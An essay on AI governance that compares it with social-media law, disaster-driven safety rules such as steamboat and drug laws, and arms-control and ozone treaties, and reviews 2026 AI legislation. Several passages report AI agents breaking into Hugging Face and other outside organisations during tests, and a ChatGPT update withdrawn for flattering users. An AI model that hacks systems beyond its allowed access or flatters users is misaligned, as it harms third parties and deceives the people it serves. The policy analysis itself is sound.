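Section 230 probably doesn't cover most of what a chatbot writes. It protects a service only for information from "another information content provider", and it defines a provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating the information. A chatbot that composes advice about suicide is creating information. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said it doesn't protect generative AI. It's less clear whether the law applies when a chatbot repeats a restaurant review word for word from a website.

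AI companies may therefore face the courts much earlier than social-media companies did. In 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company relied mainly on a First Amendment defense, and in May 2025 a judge let most of the case go ahead. Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026.

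Opponents of early AI rules draw the opposite lesson from the same history. Senator Ted Cruz credits the light regulation of the 1990s for American leadership on the internet and wants the same for AI. A related argument is that strict rules would have protected incumbents, because big firms can afford lawyers more easily than start-ups can. There is good evidence for this mechanism. Janssen and colleagues (2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after Europe's privacy law took effect in 2018, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs one of the incumbents, called for more internet regulation in 2019.

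But light rules didn't keep social media competitive either. Facebook bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, and it dominated the market until TikTok challenged it. Some of the apps that vanished in Europe may also have depended on data they shouldn't have collected. For AI, this history supports exempting small developers from costly paperwork more than it supports having no rules.

### Which AI products are like social media?

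The comparison works best for companion chatbots and other products that companies tune to keep people using them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users excessively. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up ratings, much as social networks learned to show people whatever they clicked on. The UN panel's preliminary report attributes harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions", including targeting and amplification. Salvaggio (2026) praises that passage in an otherwise critical article, *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*.

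The strength of the social-media comparison depends partly on how AI companies make money. A company that sells advertisements earns more the longer people stay. One that charges a flat subscription can lose money on very long conversations, though it still wants customers to renew. OpenAI said in January 2026 that it would begin testing advertisements in ChatGPT, which strengthens the comparison.

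Evidence of harm from chatbots is still thin. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks in 2025 and found that the heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. They randomly assigned the kind of chatbot and conversation, but not how long people used it, so lonely people may have talked to it more. The same problem has stalled the debate about teenagers and social media for a decade. Governments could avoid repeating it by requiring companies to let outside researchers run proper trials while the products are still new.

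Social media is a poor guide to AI agents and catastrophic misuse. A feed can push a harmful post to millions of people, but it can't break into another company's computers to finish a task. Social media's harms also built up slowly across many users, which made them hard to prove but left time for researchers to argue, juries to hear evidence and companies to change their products. Meta can pay $17 billion two decades after it started, but no settlement could undo a pandemic that somebody had designed with an AI model.

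## When safety rules arrive and which have worked

Nobody could undo an engineered pandemic, so rules to prevent one have to be in place before it happens. Many people doubt that governments can manage this because they believe safety laws come only after disasters, and several famous cases support that belief.

| Disaster | Deaths | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Explosions on the steamboats *Moselle* and *Pulaski*, April and June 1838 | More than 200 | Federal boiler inspections, July 1838 |
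| Explosion on the *Saluda* and fire on the *Henry Clay*, April and July 1852 | At least 150 | Pressure tests and licensed engineers, August 1852 |
| Sinking of the *Titanic*, April 1912 | About 1,500 | American radio law, August 1912, and an international convention on safety at sea, January 1914 |
| Elixir sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine, autumn 1937 | More than 100 | Federal drug law, June 1938 |

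The first steamboat law achieved little because it gave inspectors no standard to apply, and Congress took 14 years to correct this. British rules set the number of lifeboats by a ship's tonnage, so the *Titanic* could comply with boat places for only 1,178 of the about 2,200 people it carried. The 1914 convention required a place for everyone on board.

The company behind the elixir had dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent without testing the mixture, and no law required a test. Officials could seize the elixir only because its name implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. The 1938 act required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

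Rules written after a disaster can fit that disaster too closely. In 1915 the owners of the *Eastland*, an unstable excursion ship in Chicago, added lifeboats and rafts because the sinking of the *Titanic* had raised concern about lifeboat places. The extra weight made the ship even less stable, and that July it rolled over at its dock, killing 844 people.

These cases are weaker evidence than they look, because searching for laws that followed disasters selects on the outcome. Steamboats also exploded so often that a law passed at any time would probably have come soon after an explosion. The American patent office counted 233 explosions between 1816 and 1848, or about seven a year. If they happened at random, a law passed on any date had an 83% chance of coming within three months after one, whatever Congress's reason for passing it.

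The drug law is better evidence because a bill to replace the old law had been stuck in Congress since 1933, and a version of it passed eight months after the deaths.

### Why some disasters change the law

The political scientist Thomas Birkland calls such a disaster a focusing event. In *After Disaster* (1997) he defines it as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or points to worse harm to come, and that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. A focusing event puts a problem on the agenda, and a law follows more easily if a proposal already exists and organised supporters are ready to push for it.

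The 1937 campaigners had both. The same was true after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for some 14 years before the spill, and it passed a law 17 months after it. Birkland found that hurricanes changed policy debates less than earthquakes did, partly because seismologists and engineers were organised and hurricane experts were not.

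A safety proposal that is ready when an accident happens can also be a bad one. After overhead wires killed several people in New York in the late 1880s, Thomas Edison argued for banning alternating current, which his competitors sold. He opposed burying the wires, though burying them would have made the streets safer.

Some disasters do little to change safety rules. In 1977 an influenza virus almost identical to strains from around 1950 reappeared in China and the Soviet Union. It probably came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, and it may have killed 700,000 people. Nobody established the cause at the time, so there was no scandal and no major law on laboratory safety.

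In December 2012 a gunman killed 26 people at a primary school in Connecticut. Supporters of gun control had a bill on background checks ready, but their opponents were organised too, and the bill fell six votes short in the Senate the following April.

### Rules that came first

Other rules arrived before anyone had been hurt. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain gene-splicing experiments because they feared creating microbes that might cause cancer. The next year about 140 people, including a Soviet delegation, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that the work should continue under restrictions. The United States issued guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them two years later, as the danger came to seem smaller.

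Civil nuclear power is a partial counterexample. Congress required licences for private reactors in 1954, before any company was running one, but people had already seen the effects of radiation at Hiroshima. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is a clearer counterexample, because it banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had stationed one there. The superpowers gave up little by agreeing to it, since each could already hit the other with missiles launched from the ground.

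Safety rules sometimes come before any disaster. We don't know whether they usually come after one, because nobody has counted a fair sample. A small community controlled the work in the gene-splicing case, and countries gave up little by holding back in the space case, but neither condition holds for frontier AI.

### AI laws before and after July 2026

Legislators have nevertheless passed several AI safety laws without waiting for a mass-casualty disaster.

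| Law | Adopted | Main duties for developers of the most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2024 | Assess and reduce serious risks |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | July 2026 | Undergo independent audits every year from 2028 |

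New York's law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to register by 1 January 2027, according to AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes Illinois's law as the first state law to require such audits. Illinois's governor signed it in the same month that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so legislators could not have written it in response.

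The American laws mostly make companies disclose what they are doing. None requires a developer to prove that a model is safe before releasing it. Drug law began in a similar way. An act of 1906 dealt largely with false labels and impure ingredients, and Congress required evidence of safety only after the elixir deaths. AI disclosure laws have broken the pattern of rules following deaths, but AI has not yet reached the stage at which drug law began to require evidence of safety.

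The attack on Hugging Face fits Birkland's definition fairly well. It was sudden and public, and although it killed nobody, it suggested that worse harm was possible. By 23 July two members of the House had unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. The bill has a sponsor from each party and would also require companies to report incidents (TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill*, 2026).

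In August, 51 House Democrats demanded explanations from OpenAI and Anthropic and called for hearings (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, though some were meant to help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, summed up his view of liability as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He and the Democrat Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

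Five months after the attack, Congress had passed none of these bills. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills in September. The White House preferred a voluntary accord, in which six companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models that month. In October the president created a task force to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

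California moved faster. On 9 September its governor signed two laws, one on certifying independent AI evaluators and the other on registering AI auditors. Both bills had been before the legislature since early 2025, so supporters had proposals ready, as Birkland's theory would predict.

Federal proposals may be getting stricter too. In June, Representative Lori Trahan and a Republican colleague published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Her updated bill in November instead sets a federal floor and adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). METR had by then published its estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving, so the agents' attack is not the only possible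 reason for the change.

Five months after the attack, it is too early to say that it failed to produce a federal law, since the oil-spill law took 17 months. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed on them (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). To enact a law, Democrats will need either the signature of a president who dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" in September or enough votes to override his veto. If they succeed, strict rules will have followed an incident that killed nobody, which would be much better than waiting for deaths, as happened with steamboats and drugs.

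A law passed after an incident could repeat the *Eastland* mistake by dealing only with badly isolated test computers. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, the Brennan Center's Toh (2026) wants Congress to look for systemic failures instead, which would help avoid this.

Europe's early law has the opposite problem, because its drafters had to guess which dangers to cover. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of yearly sales, and it may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic this month or next. But the AI Act exempts research, and this exemption may cover the agents' attacks on outside organisations because they happened during tests. The Commission could treat the attacks as a failure of risk assessment, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently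 assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Lawyers disagree about whether the act allows this, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

### What counts as success

Passing a law early is useful only if the law works. Its effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and nobody can observe the latter. People often judge a law by something easier to check, such as whether anyone broke it.

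Vermeer does something like this when he defines a governance failure as a bad outcome that results from a breach of existing controls. By that standard, the governance of human gene editing failed in 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genomes he had edited. He had broken Chinese rules, and a court sent him to prison for three years. But if those rules and his sentence stopped ten other scientists, they did a great deal of good. Rules may also go unbroken because nobody wanted to do what they ban.

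The best evidence that a safety rule had an effect comes from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other gases that destroy ozone. Chemists understand the reactions well enough to model what would have happened without it. In a 2009 simulation by Paul Newman and colleagues, production of these gases kept growing by 3% a year, and about two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. The actual ozone layer is slowly recovering. Industry might have cut production somewhat without a treaty, but it would have needed enormous cuts to get the same result.

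The effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 can be hard to separate from that of American pressure. South Korea, for instance, ratified the treaty in 1975 while the United States was pressing it to abandon a weapons programme. That pressure might have worked without the treaty, though the treaty gave the Americans a standard to point to and inspectors to check the result. As evidence that the treaty worked, people usually cite President Kennedy's warning in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them now, but Kennedy was giving a warning, so the gap doesn't measure the treaty's effect.

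We overstate what the Biological Weapons Convention achieved if we count the weapons its members gave up. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, three years before governments signed the treaty. Similarly, in 1985, twelve years before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, Congress ordered the army to destroy its older chemical weapons.

### Five regimes

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention | Montreal Protocol | Civil aviation safety |
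|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Stop the spread of nuclear weapons | Ban biological weapons | Ban and destroy chemical weapons | Phase out gases that destroy ozone | Prevent crashes |
| Result | Nine countries have them, four more than the treaty recognises | No open use in war, but a huge secret Soviet programme | Declared stockpiles gone by 2023, but Syria used the weapons after joining | Nearly complete phase-out | Risk of death per flight down about 97% since the 1970s |
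| Verification | International inspectors | None | International inspectors | National reports, and scientists who measure the air | Aircraft certification, audits and crash investigations |
| Suppliers | Few countries can make the material | Many laboratories | Thousands of chemical plants | A small group of companies | Two companies make most large airliners |
| Substitutes | Partly (an ally's protection, help with reactors) | Other weapons | Other weapons | New refrigerants | Not needed, as nobody gave up flying |
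| Shared interest | Strong between Washington and Moscow | Weak, since Moscow cheated from the start | Fairly strong after the Cold War | Strong | Very strong |

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated that airlines worldwide had one passenger death per 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, and one per 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Better engines and navigation would have saved many lives under any rules, so regulation doesn't explain the whole improvement.

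Scientists caught a large breach of the Montreal Protocol without inspections, even though inspections look like the obvious difference between the two weapons bans. In 2018 they reported that emissions of a banned CFC were rising, and measurements in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. This method works because CFCs drift across borders, so it would not expose a secret AI training run, which releases nothing comparable.

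Companies are also more likely to support safety rules when they can sell a substitute. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, began to support international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell replacements. AI companies have no safer product that earns as much as their current models, though narrower systems might become one if customers came to prefer them.

### What the comparative studies found

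Vermeer compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy how they were governed, and because they differ from one another. For each, he asked whether it posed security or safety risks, had both military and civilian uses, was a hard field for newcomers to enter, and depended on physical things that governments could control.

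His conclusion is that the right model depends on how AI develops:

- If AI is dangerous, expensive and tied to physical assets, governments could borrow from nuclear governance.
- If it poses little risk, they could leave most decisions to private standards bodies, as they did with the internet.
- If it is dangerous but cheap to develop, the norms of genetic engineering are a better guide than the encryption controls of the 1990s.

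In late 2026 the first and third descriptions both fit. Frontier models need enormous data centres, while open-weight models follow some months behind and anyone can copy them. Governments may therefore need one set of rules for the leading developers and another for models that have already spread.

Vermeer also argues that a pause on AI research is unlikely to succeed unless researchers agree on the risks. Biologists mostly agreed on the risks of their research in 1974. When gene editing raised harder ethical questions 40 years later, scientists couldn't even agree on whether to call for a moratorium. The AI pause that an open letter proposed in 2023 never happened. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 is a small exception, but it was one company's decision about its own models, and four customers have sued the leading developers under competition law over a coordinated slowdown.

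*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five security arrangements: the IAEA, the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arsenals, the two conventions on biological and chemical weapons, and the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms exports. It describes each one's purpose and powers, how its members make decisions, and a case in which a country broke or undermined its rules.

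Their main finding is that verification is essential. The Soviet Union employed more than 50,000 people in a secret biological weapons programme while it belonged to a treaty that had no inspections. They also find that successful agreements give leading countries extra influence and offer members some benefit, such as help with civilian technology. Agreements that need everyone's consent can stall. Russia has used its place in the Wassenaar Arrangement to block updates to the list of controlled goods, and the other members have no way to expel it.

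The evidence on verification is more mixed than the finding suggests. Wasil and colleagues credit surprise "challenge inspections" with a crucial part in the chemical weapons treaty's success, but no member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. The threat may have deterred cheating, or members may have judged that a request would do them too much political harm. The paper also gives two reasons why the United States rejected an inspection plan for biological weapons in 2001: the plan would have exposed company secrets, and it would have missed cheats. Both can be true, but an AI treaty would need a different remedy for each problem.

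In two of the five cases, people with inside knowledge exposed the violation before inspectors did. An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear sites in 2002, and a defector told Britain about the Soviet biological programme in 1989. California's whistleblower protections could therefore matter more than they seem to, especially because a company's employees may be the only people who know what an unreleased model can do.

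Daley adds that inspectors who see enough to confirm that a country is complying also see things it wants to hide. Better AI tools would help them infer more from the same data, so a country might permit less inspection as the tools improve. He also stresses that verification can't give countries an interest in restraint if they have none.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how countries can leave eight agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol. Their exit terms mostly cover a country that wants to leave early, and none of the eight sets conditions for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose.

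That gap matters more for AI, because countries that limit training would give up large economic gains and would want to know when they could resume. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. A country could withdraw in an emergency with four months' notice, which is roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. Basing the notice period on construction time is sensible, though the period would need to shrink if construction sped up.

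Other details can be settled later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which offers draft treaty language, points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty left the specifics of inspection to later agreements between each country and the IAEA.

A treaty also doesn't have to include every country at the start. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that some proposals favour a treaty between two countries as more feasible in the near term. START, the main precedent, shows that a war unrelated to missile counts can end inspections. Russia stopped allowing them in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty the next year, blaming Western support for Ukraine.

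### How far AI meets the conditions

Five conditions come up repeatedly in this record.

| Condition | Cases that support it | Case that complicates it | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can detect cheating | Ozone, nuclear and chemical weapons | START had inspections until Russia stopped them | Partly, since large data centres are visible but their work isn't |
| There are few suppliers | Ozone, nuclear weapons, aviation | Chemical weapons, with thousands of plants | Yes for advanced chips and frontier models, no for published weights |
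| Members get a substitute or a benefit | Ozone, nuclear weapons | Orbital weapons, which countries gave up without one | Mostly no |
| The leading powers want the same result | Ozone, aviation, nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons, which Syria used despite wide agreement | No for limits on development, perhaps for keeping models from terrorists |
| Members can update the rules quickly | Ozone, aviation | The Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose text has never changed | Untested |

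The evidence for this list is thin. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and the five regimes compared above cover at most five of them. Several conditions also occur together in the Montreal Protocol, so we can't tell which of them contributed to its success. The studies by Vermeer, Wasil and Finke list 17 cases, but only 13 are different, because nuclear non-proliferation appears in all three studies, and START and the biological weapons treaty appear in two each. Nearly all of the cases are agreements that governments reached. The same conditions might have been present in negotiations that collapsed, and not have helped.

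Shared interest is the condition most likely to be necessary, because countries without it don't sign a treaty, or they sign and cheat. It is also the condition the United States and China most clearly lack on limiting frontier AI, so a treaty modelled on the Montreal Protocol looks unlikely for now.

Aviation is a more useful model in the meantime, because a government can apply much of it at home. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash, but the airline had warned only its own pilots. In 1976 NASA began collecting confidential reports of near misses from every airline, and regulators agreed not to punish most pilots who reported honest mistakes.

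The new state laws on incident reports could do something similar for AI if regulators share the lessons with rival developers. Regulators would also need their own experts. American regulators had left much of the safety assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing before two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

Regulators made flying safer by studying thousands of small failures and a few hundred terrible ones. The attacks by AI agents in 2026 were small enough for regulators to learn from in the same way. Lessons from an AI failure that killed millions would come too late for those people, so this approach can protect people only from dangers that first appear in a milder form.
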